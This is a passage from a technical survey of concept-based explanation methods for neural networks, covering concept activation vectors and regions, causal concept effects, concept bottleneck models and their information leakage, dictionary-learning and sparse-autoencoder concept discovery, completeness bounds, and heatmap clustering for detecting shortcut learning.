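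Their alternative, the concept activation region (CAR), requires only that examples of the concept form clusters. It uses a function κ that is close to 1 for activations near each other and close to 0 for activations far apart. The "concept density" at a point a is

ρ(a) = average κ(a, striped example) − average κ(a, plain example).

At the zebra corner of the square, half of the striped examples are close by and none of the plain ones are, so the density is about 0.5. At the cow corner it is about −0.5. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar use κ to fit a classifier with a curved boundary, and the region is everything on the striped side. The class-level score, TCAR, is the share of the class's photographs whose activations fall inside the region.

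Crabbé and van der Schaar compared TCAR and TCAV scores with how often each concept occurs in each class according to human labels. TCAR's correlation with this frequency was 1.00 for handwritten digits, 0.99 for heartbeat recordings and 0.86 for birds, against 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. For example, TCAV linked American crows with yellow wings. They conclude that TCAR is more faithful, but the comparison favours it because TCAR measures how often the network registers a concept in members of a class, which is close to the frequency it is judged against. TCAR never uses the class score, so a network that recognised crows by their beaks alone would still get a high TCAR score for "black wings" if it also encoded wing colour. They also made the comparison on the last layer before the output, where TCAV scores tend to be close to 0 or 1.

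The evidence that flat boundaries often fit badly is stronger. On new examples, the curved classifiers identified concepts substantially more accurately than the flat ones, especially in deep layers. But a flat boundary was enough in one application. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network on the records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it. Linear classifiers could identify each man's cancer grade from the network's activations with 90 to 100% accuracy. The inputs didn't include the grade, but they did include two scores that determine it.

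*Network Dissection* (2017) uses a much simpler probe, a single unit of a convolutional layer. Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, many of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they take the places where its activation is in the top 0.5% and compare them with the places that people marked as, say, "lamp". The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area that either covers. If a unit highlights 1,000 pixels, the lamps cover 1,500 and the overlap is 100, the score is 100/2,400, or about 0.042. That is just above the threshold of 0.04, so a unit can count as a lamp detector while missing most of the lamp pixels.

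Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts better than other directions in the activation space. They mixed the 256 units of one layer with a random rotation, which loses no information because the rest of the network can undo it. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so single units match concepts much better than random directions do.

Single units aren't as good as directions fitted to a concept. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, point out that a layer has far fewer units than there are concepts in a complicated scene, so at least some concepts must be spread over several units. They learned a weight for each unit, which makes the probe a direction much like a CAV. On average, these combinations outperformed the best single unit at both locating and detecting concepts, and for some colours they were up to four times as good. In the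 last convolutional layer of a standard network, detecting a scene took about 15 units, and most other kinds of concept took about 50. Many units also contributed to several unrelated concepts. A label such as "lamp unit" can therefore mislead, because the unit may also help encode other concepts, and other units may help encode lamps.

*Network Dissection* and *Net2Vec* do not explain why the network chose a class, because neither uses the class score. People still call them global, in another sense of the word. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) calls them global because they represent a concept by the same unit or vector in every image, and it contrasts them with vectors fitted to individual images. This sense of "global" describes how a method represents a concept and does not specify how many predictions an explanation covers.

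### Intervention in place of correlation

TCAV does use the class score, but its CAV depends on which photographs contain the concept. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) describes a collection of street photographs in which bicycles usually appear with cars. Even if a classifier has learned to ignore the cars, so that editing them out of a photograph leaves its bicycle score unchanged, a method based on correlation can still report that "car" matters for "bicycle".

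Their measure, the causal concept effect, is

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

where f(I) is the classifier's output for image I. The notation do(C = 1) means adding the concept to an image while leaving everything else alone, which is different from selecting images that already contain it. CaCE is thus the average change in output when someone puts the concept in.

Goyal and colleagues tested this on images of a single coloured bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network learned to ignore colour and gave the same answer when they recoloured a bar, so the causal effect of colour was zero. But TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, the maximum, probably because most of the green examples were vertical and the "green" CAV therefore pointed partly towards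 "vertical". When they trained a network on data with balanced colours, TCAV correctly gave colour no importance.

Recolouring a bar is easy, but there is no simple way to change only the doctor's gender in a photograph. Goyal and colleagues train a generative model to produce pairs of images meant to differ only in the concept. However, the generator learns from data with the same correlations, so it may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle. They expect the method to reduce confounding but not remove it.

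CaCE keeps the magnitude of a concept's effect, which TCAV discards, but it still averages the effect over individual images. If adding a concept raises the output by 0.3 in half of the images and lowers it by 0.3 in the rest, CaCE is zero.

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* instead uses the probability that changing a concept would be enough to change the model's decision. It also includes a causal model of the concepts, so that making a person older also makes grey hair and glasses more likely. The probability can be calculated for one photograph or a whole group. In tests on a classifier that labels celebrity photographs "young" or "old", the probability that making the person old would change the label from young to old was 0.972 across everyone labelled young, but 0.121 for one woman.

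The study's second classifier, which labels faces as attractive or not, allows a direct comparison with TCAV. For women without arched eyebrows whom it had labelled unattractive, the TCAV score for adding arched eyebrows was 0.995, while the probability that adding them would change the label was 0.034. Both numbers can be right, because arched eyebrows could raise almost every woman's attractiveness score by too little to change the label. The results for men are harder to reconcile. TCAV implied that removing arched eyebrows from men who had them would raise the attractiveness score in only about 1% of cases, yet removing them in generated images changed the label to "attractive" in 21%.

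The study attributes such differences to TCAV picking up other features that tend to accompany arched eyebrows. That is plausible, but the generated images may also contain unintended changes, and the researchers checked them only by eye. Even with a perfect CAV and perfect images, the two methods could disagree because TCAV's derivative measures the effect of a tiny change, while editing a photograph makes a large one.

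### Concept bottleneck models

The methods so far search a trained network for a concept that it may not have learned. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) instead train the network to represent the concepts in a known layer. A concept bottleneck model computes f(g(x)), where g turns the input x into a short list of concept values and f turns those values into the output. To build one, a developer resizes a layer of an ordinary network to have one neuron per concept and trains each neuron to match human labels. The labels are needed only during training.

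Koh and colleagues built one model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs, and another that recognises 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The X-ray model was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network, but the best bird model was slightly less accurate, with an error rate of 19.9% against 17.5%. Both models predicted their concepts much better than a linear probe did from an ordinary network. For birds, the average concept error was 3% in the bottleneck models and 9% with the probe.

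Such a model gives a concept account of every single prediction, because each input has its own list of concept values. Suppose a small model computes

zebra score = 2·striped + hooves, and horse score = 1 + hooves.

In the muddy zebra example, the model detects stripes at 0.1 and hooves at 0.9. The zebra score is 1.1 and the horse score 1.9, so the model predicts "horse", and the list shows that it missed the stripes. If a user sees faint stripes under the mud and sets "striped" to 1, the zebra score rises to 2.9 and the prediction changes to "zebra". The weights in the two formulas also describe the whole model, but such weights are available only if f is simple. Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer for the birds but a three-layer network for the X-rays.

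Being able to correct concepts is an advantage over post hoc methods. Koh and colleagues point out that even an accurate probe for "narrow joint space" doesn't show how to change the network's activations to correct that concept alone. In their X-ray model, replacing the two most useful concept values with the true ones reduced the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. These corrections were simulated with existing labels, so they don't show how well a radiologist would do. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because they assumed that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same attributes.

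Corrections also depend on how the developer trains the model. In independent training, f learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, g comes first and f learns from its predictions. In joint training, both learn together by minimising

(error in the output) + λ · (error in the concepts),

where the developer chooses λ. Independent training produced the X-ray model that benefited most from corrections, although it was slightly worse without them. When λ was very small in joint training, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the X-ray model slightly worse. Its concept neurons had come to stand for something else.

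The account also doesn't explain why the model predicts a concept such as stripes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used saliency maps to check which pixels affected individual concept predictions. Sinha and Zhang (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that the maps highlighted irrelevant background as well as the part of the image that showed the concept.

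### Information leakage

The main objection to concept bottleneck models is that the concept values can carry more information than their names suggest. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and removed every four and five from the data. The true value of both concepts was always "no", so the model should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

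It could do this because the concept values were "soft", meaning probabilities. A digit that looks a little like a four gets a slightly higher value for that concept than one that looks nothing like it. f learned to use these small differences, which show roughly where the image lies among all the others. Mahinpei and colleagues had used sequential training, in which g is trained without the final task, so the leak didn't come from optimizing g for accuracy on that task. A reader of the explanation would conclude that resembling a four is evidence about whether a digit is odd, even though the dataset contained no fours.

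*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the correct answer, c the yes-or-no concept values, ĉ the soft ones, and H the uncertainty that remains about y. In the digit example, c never varies, so it leaves the full uncertainty of one bit. An accuracy of 69% implies that ĉ leaves at most about 0.89 bits, so at least 0.11 bits leaked.

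Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In a second experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the model had neurons for only two. The true values of those two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875. The model reached 0.999 because joint training had hidden information about the third concept in the two neurons. Neither adding a spare neuron for the missing concept nor forcing the neurons to be uncorrelated reliably helped. The weights in f also made one concept look more important than it was.

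One response is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 before passing it to f. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data with deliberately uninformative concepts, and accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. Rounding may not fully solve the problem, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together still reveal a surprising amount about an image. Sinha and Zhang report that hard values leak more than soft ones, but this reverses the original finding.

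Rounding also tends to reduce accuracy, so some developers add a side channel, a direct connection from the input to the output that bypasses the concepts. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that this sacrifices both interpretability and the ability to intervene. If a user sets "striped" to 0, the side channel may still pass information about stripes to the output.

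Another approach is to penalise the concept layer for keeping information about the input that the task doesn't need. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies such a penalty to six kinds of bottleneck model on three image datasets and reports higher accuracy with much less leakage. By contrast, concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, which improves accuracy. However, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that richer representations tend to leak more.

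Measurements in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) agree, though they come from a single training run per model. Leakage, the surplus information about the answer in each concept, was 0.098 for an embedding model and 0.052 for a standard bottleneck. A model called ECBM scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so a low leakage score is not evidence that a model uses its concepts.

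*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is benign. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete. If nobody labelled "has scales", a model confined to the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles, and few people will use an inaccurate model. Espinosa Zarlenga, who helped develop concept embedding models, proposes allowing leakage but training the model to also perform well when a user has set every concept to its true value. A good model is then one whose answers improve when users correct its concepts.

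This is a reasonable standard for a radiologist who wants to correct a model, but a weaker one for someone who only reads the explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. That seems to understate what such a model can explain. A model that uses only yes-or-no values for its listed concepts may often be wrong about reptiles, but those concepts still determine every answer it gives. In a leaky model, two photographs with the same concepts present can get different answers, and the names of the concepts don't explain why.

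## Theory: how concepts are discovered inside a trained model

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of beforehand. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) argue that this severely limits what an analyst can find out. They found that in a widely used image classifier, the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Of the 50 training photographs they checked, 48 showed a jersey. An analyst who tested only "ball", "hoop" and "wooden floor" would have missed this.

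Discovery methods search a model's activations for patterns that recur across many inputs. People then look at examples of each pattern and name it. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that the main methods all solve versions of dictionary learning, the problem of expressing activations as combinations of a limited set of directions.

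Suppose a layer has three activations and the dictionary contains the directions (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). A photograph with activations (4, 3, 5) is then

(4, 3, 5) = 2·(2, 0, 1) + 3·(0, 1, 1).

The coefficients 2 and 3 give the strength of each direction in this photograph. If the photographs with the highest coefficients for (2, 0, 1) all show stripes, and those for (0, 1, 1) all show grass, an analyst would name the directions "striped" and "grass". For many photographs, let each row of a matrix A hold the activations of one photograph, each row of U its coefficients, and each column of W one direction. Dictionary learning looks for the U and W that minimise

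‖A − UWᵀ‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The methods place different constraints on U and W:

| Method | Constraint | A photograph of stripes on grass |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering (ACE) | Each input uses exactly one direction | Counts as one or the other |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Directions are perpendicular | Can contain a negative amount of a direction |
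| Non-negative matrix factorisation (ICE, CRAFT) | No negative numbers in U or W | Contains some of each |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Few coefficients differ from zero | Uses a few directions out of thousands |

A direction can be useful for rebuilding activations without affecting the class score. If the zebra score is z₁ − z₂ + z₃, the photograph above scores 4 − 3 + 5 = 6. Each unit of "striped" adds 2 − 0 + 1 = 3 to the score, while each unit of "grass" adds 0 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the stripes account for all 6 points. Discovery therefore needs a separate step to measure importance, as tests of named concepts do.

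### ACE

ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), Ghorbani and colleagues' method, needs about 50 photographs of one class. It cuts each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so the pieces include textures, parts of objects and whole objects. It then enlarges every piece to the network's input size and records the activations of a late layer. It uses k-means clustering to group pieces with similar activations, and discards pieces that don't resemble the rest of their cluster. Each remaining cluster is a concept, and its pieces serve as the examples for a TCAV score.

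Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether such concepts were enough for a prediction by pasting pieces of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the network correctly labeled more than 80% of these images. Patches of zebra skin, for instance, were enough for the network to predict "zebra" without the animal's shape.

ACE's clustering is crude because it has to put a piece that contains both stripes and grass into a single cluster. ACE also provides no way to reconstruct the model's output from the concepts. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that an analyst therefore can't tell how much information the explanation has lost in the discarded pieces and in the distances between the remaining pieces and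 their cluster centres.

### ICE and CRAFT

Zhang and colleagues' method, ICE, replaces clustering with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Many networks set negative activations to zero, and NMF keeps the coefficients and directions non-negative too. Concepts therefore cannot cancel one another out, which tends to produce directions that represent parts of an object.

ICE works on the last convolutional layer and treats each position in the layer's grid as a separate row of A. Each concept therefore has a coefficient at every position, and these coefficients form a heatmap. In many networks the class score is a weighted sum of this layer's activations, averaged over positions, so each concept has a fixed weight for the class. A concept's contribution to a photograph's class score is that weight times the concept's average coefficient.

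The analyst can also run ICE in reverse by rebuilding the activations from the coefficients, then pass them through the rest of the network and compare the outputs with the original ones. When Zhang and colleagues classified images from the rebuilt activations, accuracy fell by 2 to 5% with 30 or more concepts per class.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, also use NMF, but on random crops of photographs. They choose photographs that the model assigns to the class, including wrongly, because the aim is to explain the model and not the labels. The objective is

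minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖² over U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0,

where each row of A holds the activations of one crop. To explain a new photograph with activations a, CRAFT keeps W fixed and looks for the coefficients u ≥ 0 that minimise ½‖a − uWᵀ‖².

Late layers tend to blend the concepts of a class because they serve to separate classes. If a concept looks muddled, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it and factorises their activations in an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts.

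For importance, CRAFT uses a measure from sensitivity analysis instead of TCAV's derivative. It multiplies each coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the model's output Y. The total Sobol index of concept i is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except the i-th)] / Var(Y),

the share of the variation in the output that remains, on average, when all the other multipliers are fixed. If Y = 2m₁ + m₂, the two terms have variances of 4/12 and 1/12, so the indices are 0.8 and 0.2. Unlike a derivative, the index takes account of large changes and of interactions between concepts. But it can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the score.

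CRAFT can also trace each concept back to the pixels. In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap shows which parts of the picture mattered, whereas CRAFT's maps attribute the mistake to two concepts, which Fel, Picard and colleagues call "dirt" and "ski pants". People in photographs of shovels are often clearing snow in ski pants, and the network seems to have mistaken the spacesuit for ski pants.

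### Sparse autoencoders

ACE, ICE and CRAFT usually fit a separate, small dictionary for each class. A sparse autoencoder learns one large dictionary from the activations of all kinds of inputs. It often has many more directions than the layer has activations, on the theory that networks pack more concepts into a layer than it has units. For activations a, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc·a + b_enc) and â = W_dec·z + b_dec,

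where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of W_dec are the directions, which researchers usually call features, and z holds their coefficients. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ·(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. With λ = 0.01, a feature with a coefficient of 1 is worth using only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.01. A popular variant, the TopK autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps the k largest coefficients.

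Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a standard sparse autoencoder to a network that recognises 70 families of aircraft. The autoencoder represented the 768 activations at each position of a late layer using 8,192 features. Its reconstructions captured 99.78% of the variance in the original activations. Many features had a recognisable theme, such as cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings.

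Sharma studied eight of these features closely, and none responded to only one concept. One responded mainly to the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737, but sometimes to the engines. Blurring the area around a feature's strongest response changed the network's prediction in 22% of images, against 4.5% for a random area. But switching off the feature itself, at every position, lowered the class score by only 0.098 on average and never changed a prediction. So a feature can mark an important part of an image without being important on its own. Sharma attributes this to the network spreading its evidence over many features, all of which are removed from an area when it is blurred. The eight features were hand-picked, so others might behave differently.

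### How much of the model the concepts capture

In 2020, Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed considering completeness when choosing concepts. According to Kůr and colleagues, the completeness score measures how accurately the rest of the network can classify inputs from the concepts alone, relative to the original accuracy. ConceptSHAP then divides this score among the concepts. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes the method as the direct successor of ACE, with extra criteria for the clustering.

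Kůr and colleagues' own framework, from September 2026, covers all of the discovery methods above and compares the model's outputs rather than its accuracy. It splits a model into two parts,

f = g∘h,

where h turns an input into the activations of the chosen layer and the "head" g turns those activations into the output. A concept encoder E converts the activations into concept coefficients, and a decoder D converts the coefficients back into activations. Three errors follow, each of them a root mean square over a set of inputs:

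- **Reconstruction error** is the distance between the real activations h(x) and the rebuilt ones, D(E(h(x))).
- **Fidelity error** is the difference between the model's output and the output that g gives for the rebuilt activations.
- **Model completeness error** is the smallest difference that any head could achieve if it received the concept coefficients and tried to reproduce the model's output.

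Kůr and colleagues prove that

model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L · reconstruction error,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of g, the largest factor by which g can magnify a change in the activations.

If g(z) = 2z₁ + z₂ and the decoder rebuilds (1, 1) as (1, 0.9), the reconstruction error is 0.1. The output falls from 3 to 2.9, so the fidelity error is also 0.1. L is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24, so the bound is about 0.22. The fidelity error is below the bound because the mistake is in z₂, to which g is less sensitive. An equally large mistake in the direction of (2, 1) would have reached the bound.

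The other inequality holds because the decoder followed by g is only one of the heads that could be applied to the coefficients. Suppose all activations have the form (t, t), and the encoder correctly outputs t but the decoder returns (t, 0.9t). The decoder's error makes the rebuilt score 2.9t instead of 3t, so the fidelity error isn't zero. But a head that multiplies the coefficient t by 3 recovers the score exactly, so the model completeness error is zero.

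Kůr and colleagues tested the bounds on an image classifier with 5, 25 and 50 concepts from five discovery methods. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth at an earlier point. As in the example, most of the reconstruction error was in directions that have little effect on the head's output. Training new heads on the coefficients reduced the error by at most about 9%, so the decoders had lost little information that these heads could recover. Because the bound is loose, it is better to measure the fidelity error directly when possible.

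Completeness is also a weak requirement on its own. In a concept bottleneck model, the concept values are the activations, so the encoder and decoder change nothing and all three errors are zero. The errors are zero even if the values leak information beyond the concepts they are named for. The guarantees don't cover TCAV, because it has no decoder.

### When contributions add up

Users often want to know how much each concept contributed to a prediction, and Kůr and colleagues consider three ways to measure this. Insertion adds one concept to an empty set and records the change in output, while occlusion removes one concept from the full set and records the change. Gradient times input multiplies each concept's coefficient by the gradient of the output with respect to that coefficient, just as it does with pixel values.

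If the decoder and the head are both weighted sums plus constants, the three rules give the same contributions. In the example, let the directions be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with coefficients 1 and 0.9. The contributions are then 2 and 0.9. They add up to 2.9, the score of the rebuilt activations, but the model's actual score is 3. So even when the contributions add up exactly to the rebuilt score, their sum differs from the model's output by the fidelity error.

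The concepts' contributions may not add up to the output when the head is not a weighted sum, which is usually the case when an analyst explains an early layer, or a probability instead of a class score. If the output is v₁·v₂ for concept coefficients v₁ = 2 and v₂ = 3, occlusion and gradient times input credit each concept with all 6 points, as they would with two input features. Insertion gives each concept 0, because neither has any effect alone. Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, applied to the concepts, would again divide the 6 equally.

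Kůr and colleagues also bound this extra discrepancy by the curvature of the combined decoder and head, multiplied by a term that grows with the size of the coefficients. For v₁·v₂ at (2, 3), the bound is 13 and the actual discrepancy is 6. For a real network with a nonlinear decoder, the bounds were around 2,000 and the discrepancies were below 5, so the bound is too loose to be very informative in practice.

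### Why one scope label does not fit

Ghorbani and colleagues call ACE a global method because it explains a whole class, while Zhang and colleagues say that ICE gives both local and global explanations. "Global" and "local" refer to different parts of an explanation. The dictionary comes from many inputs, and every photograph of the class shares it. In the example with stripes and grass, every photograph also shares the 3 points per unit of "striped", because the zebra score is a weighted sum. But the coefficient of 2 and the resulting contribution of 6 points belong to one photograph. If the score were not a weighted sum, the points per unit would also vary between photographs, and only the dictionary would be shared.

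The dictionary can also vary in scope. ACE fits it to one class, while a sparse autoencoder usually fits it to a whole dataset. Researchers can also summarise contributions over any group of inputs. Fel, Boutin and colleagues grouped photographs of a class by the concepts that contributed most to each. For "espresso", the main concept was foam in some photographs, latte art or the cup's handle in others, and the coffee itself in the largest group.

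Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, explicitly separate global from local explanations. They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the computation between layers, so that its weights connect concepts in one layer to concepts in later ones. These weights are the same for every input and give a "global concept circuit", while the coefficients for one image give an "instance concept circuit".

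But the weights alone described the model's general behaviour rather poorly. Chen and colleagues tested this on CLIP, an image model that learned from captions, by removing the ten concepts with the strongest connections for each of 50 classes. Accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.48. When they also weighted each connection by how often its two concepts occur together in a dataset, removing the top ten reduced accuracy to 0.22. The more useful global explanation therefore depended on the choice of dataset as well as the model.

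### What a low reconstruction error leaves open

A dictionary can rebuild activations very well and still be hard for people to understand. Zhang and colleagues compared PCA, clustering and NMF, and found that PCA reproduced the model's outputs best. They also showed 157 people a picture with one concept highlighted and asked them to choose the matching concept from five. Participants were right 63 to 81% of the time with NMF, depending on the network and dataset, but only 38 to 57% with PCA. Guessing would give 20%.

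Multi-dimensional concept discovery, another method that Kůr and colleagues discuss, reduces the reconstruction error to zero by definition, because it treats whatever its other concepts miss as one more concept. The contributions then add up, but nobody can say what the leftover concept means. Kůr and colleagues say that their guarantees concern outputs and that the meaning of concepts needs a separate evaluation.

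A low reconstruction error also does not show that the dictionary is the only possible one. Suppose the first activation measures stripes, the second measures hooves, and three photographs have activations (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct all three exactly. So do (3, 1) and (1, 3), because (2, 2) is half their sum. The second dictionary needs fewer non-zero coefficients, so a sparsity penalty would favour it, even though both of its directions mix stripes with hooves.

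*PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, notes that infinitely many overcomplete dictionaries can achieve the same reconstruction and sparsity. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026), however, connects sparse autoencoders to classical theorems that guarantee a unique dictionary under certain conditions, including a strict limit on how many concepts each input uses. The three photographs don't meet such a limit because each contains both stripes and hooves.

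In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders find the right directions in artificial data where these are known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features while capturing about 71% of the variance. That 71% is far below the 99.78% in Sharma's study, so the result doesn't show how many features a more accurate autoencoder would find.

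The true features of a real network are unknown, so researchers often check whether a second training run finds the same features as the first. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, two runs shared only 30% of their features. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than those with a sparsity penalty.

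Vision models have the same problem. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) matched the directions from different runs as closely as possible and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. They interpret this, as a first approximation, as half of the concepts surviving and half being new, though the average would be the same if every direction had moved by 60 degrees. In one case, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no close counterpart in another run, so a user would get a noticeably different explanation of the same model.

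More recent studies have found higher stability. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language models with suitable design choices. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the small language model GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

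Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to superficial patterns. Automatically written descriptions mentioned a substring, such as a fragment of a word, for 39% of the unstable features and 11% of the stable ones. Taken together, though, the unstable features occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run. The runs seem to have used different axes for that region, as the two dictionaries for stripes and hooves do.

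Training settings explain part of the variation between studies. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders on a small language model with 512 activations in the chosen layer. When each input used 64 features, about 64% of features were stable across three runs. This share fell to 56% with 128 features per input and 3% with 256. Longer training raised stability considerably at 64 and 128 features per input. All runs used the data in the same order, which probably made their features easier to match.

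Lim and colleagues can also predict a feature's stability without a second run. The best single predictor is how close the feature's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features were the most stable, although the researchers had expected isolated ones to be. Combining this measure with five other simple statistics gave an AUROC of 0.87. Such predictions could help an analyst decide which features to trust.

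Several groups have tried to make the dictionaries more stable. Fel, Lubana and colleagues require every direction to be a weighted average of real activations. They report that a slightly relaxed version of this constraint gives much higher stability without worse reconstruction. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that their runs shared the same initial dictionary, so the agreement between runs doesn't show that training from different starting points gives the same result. *Aligned Training* (2026) repeats the objection, but it cites concurrent work by its own authors, so it isn't independent support. The paper proposes tying each feature's encoder weights to its direction, which also improved agreement between runs.

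Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, attribute the inconsistency to the encoder, which computes all coefficients in a single step. They instead search for the best coefficients for each input, much as CRAFT does for a new photograph. Across four vision and language settings, their directions were 17.6% more consistent than the average of six sparse autoencoders, and their coefficients were 35.9% more consistent. Consistent coefficients matter for local explanations because a concept's contribution to one prediction depends on its coefficient as well as its direction. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), coefficients can vary between runs even where the dictionary is fairly stable.

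Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to break up the activation space, not a complete list of what the model uses. An analyst who finds no "striped" feature in one autoencoder therefore can't conclude that the network ignores stripes. Another training run might find one, and a TCAV test with labelled pictures of stripes would be a more direct check.

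## Theory: methods that connect local and global explanations

Researchers can connect local and global explanations by explaining many predictions separately and combining the results, or by taking a concept that means the same thing for every input and calculating how much it contributed to one prediction. ICE and CRAFT take the second approach, using concepts they discover.

### Averaging attributions

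The simplest way to combine local explanations is to average them over a dataset. The table does this for two models and two inputs, using Integrated Gradients or SHAP with baseline (0, 0):

| | x₁·x₂: score of x₁ | x₁·x₂: score of x₂ | 1.5·x₁ + x₂: score of x₁ | 1.5·x₁ + x₂: score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (2, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Input (−2, 3) | −3 | −3 | −3 | 3 |
| Signed mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
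| Mean absolute value | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both features strongly affect x₁·x₂, but their signed means are zero because the positive and negative scores cancel. The mean absolute value avoids this but hides whether a feature raises or lowers the output. It also doesn't distinguish the two models, whereas the individual scores do. x₂ equals 3 in both inputs, but in the first model its score changes from 3 to −3, so its effect must depend on the other feature.

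An average attribution also depends on the data. If 90% of inputs were (2, 3) and the rest were (−2, 3), the mean signed attribution for each feature of x₁·x₂ would be 2.4, although the model would be the same.

As Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Best of both worlds*, averaging doesn't work for the individual pixels of photographs.

### Clustering heatmaps

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) sorts heatmaps into groups instead of averaging them. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) introduced it to find classifiers that get the right answer for the wrong reason. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

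To use SpRAy, the analyst computes an LRP heatmap for every photograph of interest, usually all those of one class, and adds up the relevance within each cell of a coarser grid. SpRAy then measures how similar the heatmaps are and applies spectral clustering, which links similar heatmaps in a network and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. The eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links suggest how many groups there are. A person then looks at the photographs in each group and works out what they have in common.

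The best-known result concerns an image classifier that recognised horses. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection carried a source tag, a text watermark naming where the picture came from. In some of these photographs, the relevance fell on the tag. The classifier had learned to use the tag as evidence of a horse, but this did not show in its accuracy because the test photographs carried the tag too.

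*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) repeats the analysis on handwritten digits, where the right answer is known. Half of the zeros were red and all the other digits were white. SpRAy separated the zeros into two groups, one the model recognised by colour and one it recognised by shape.

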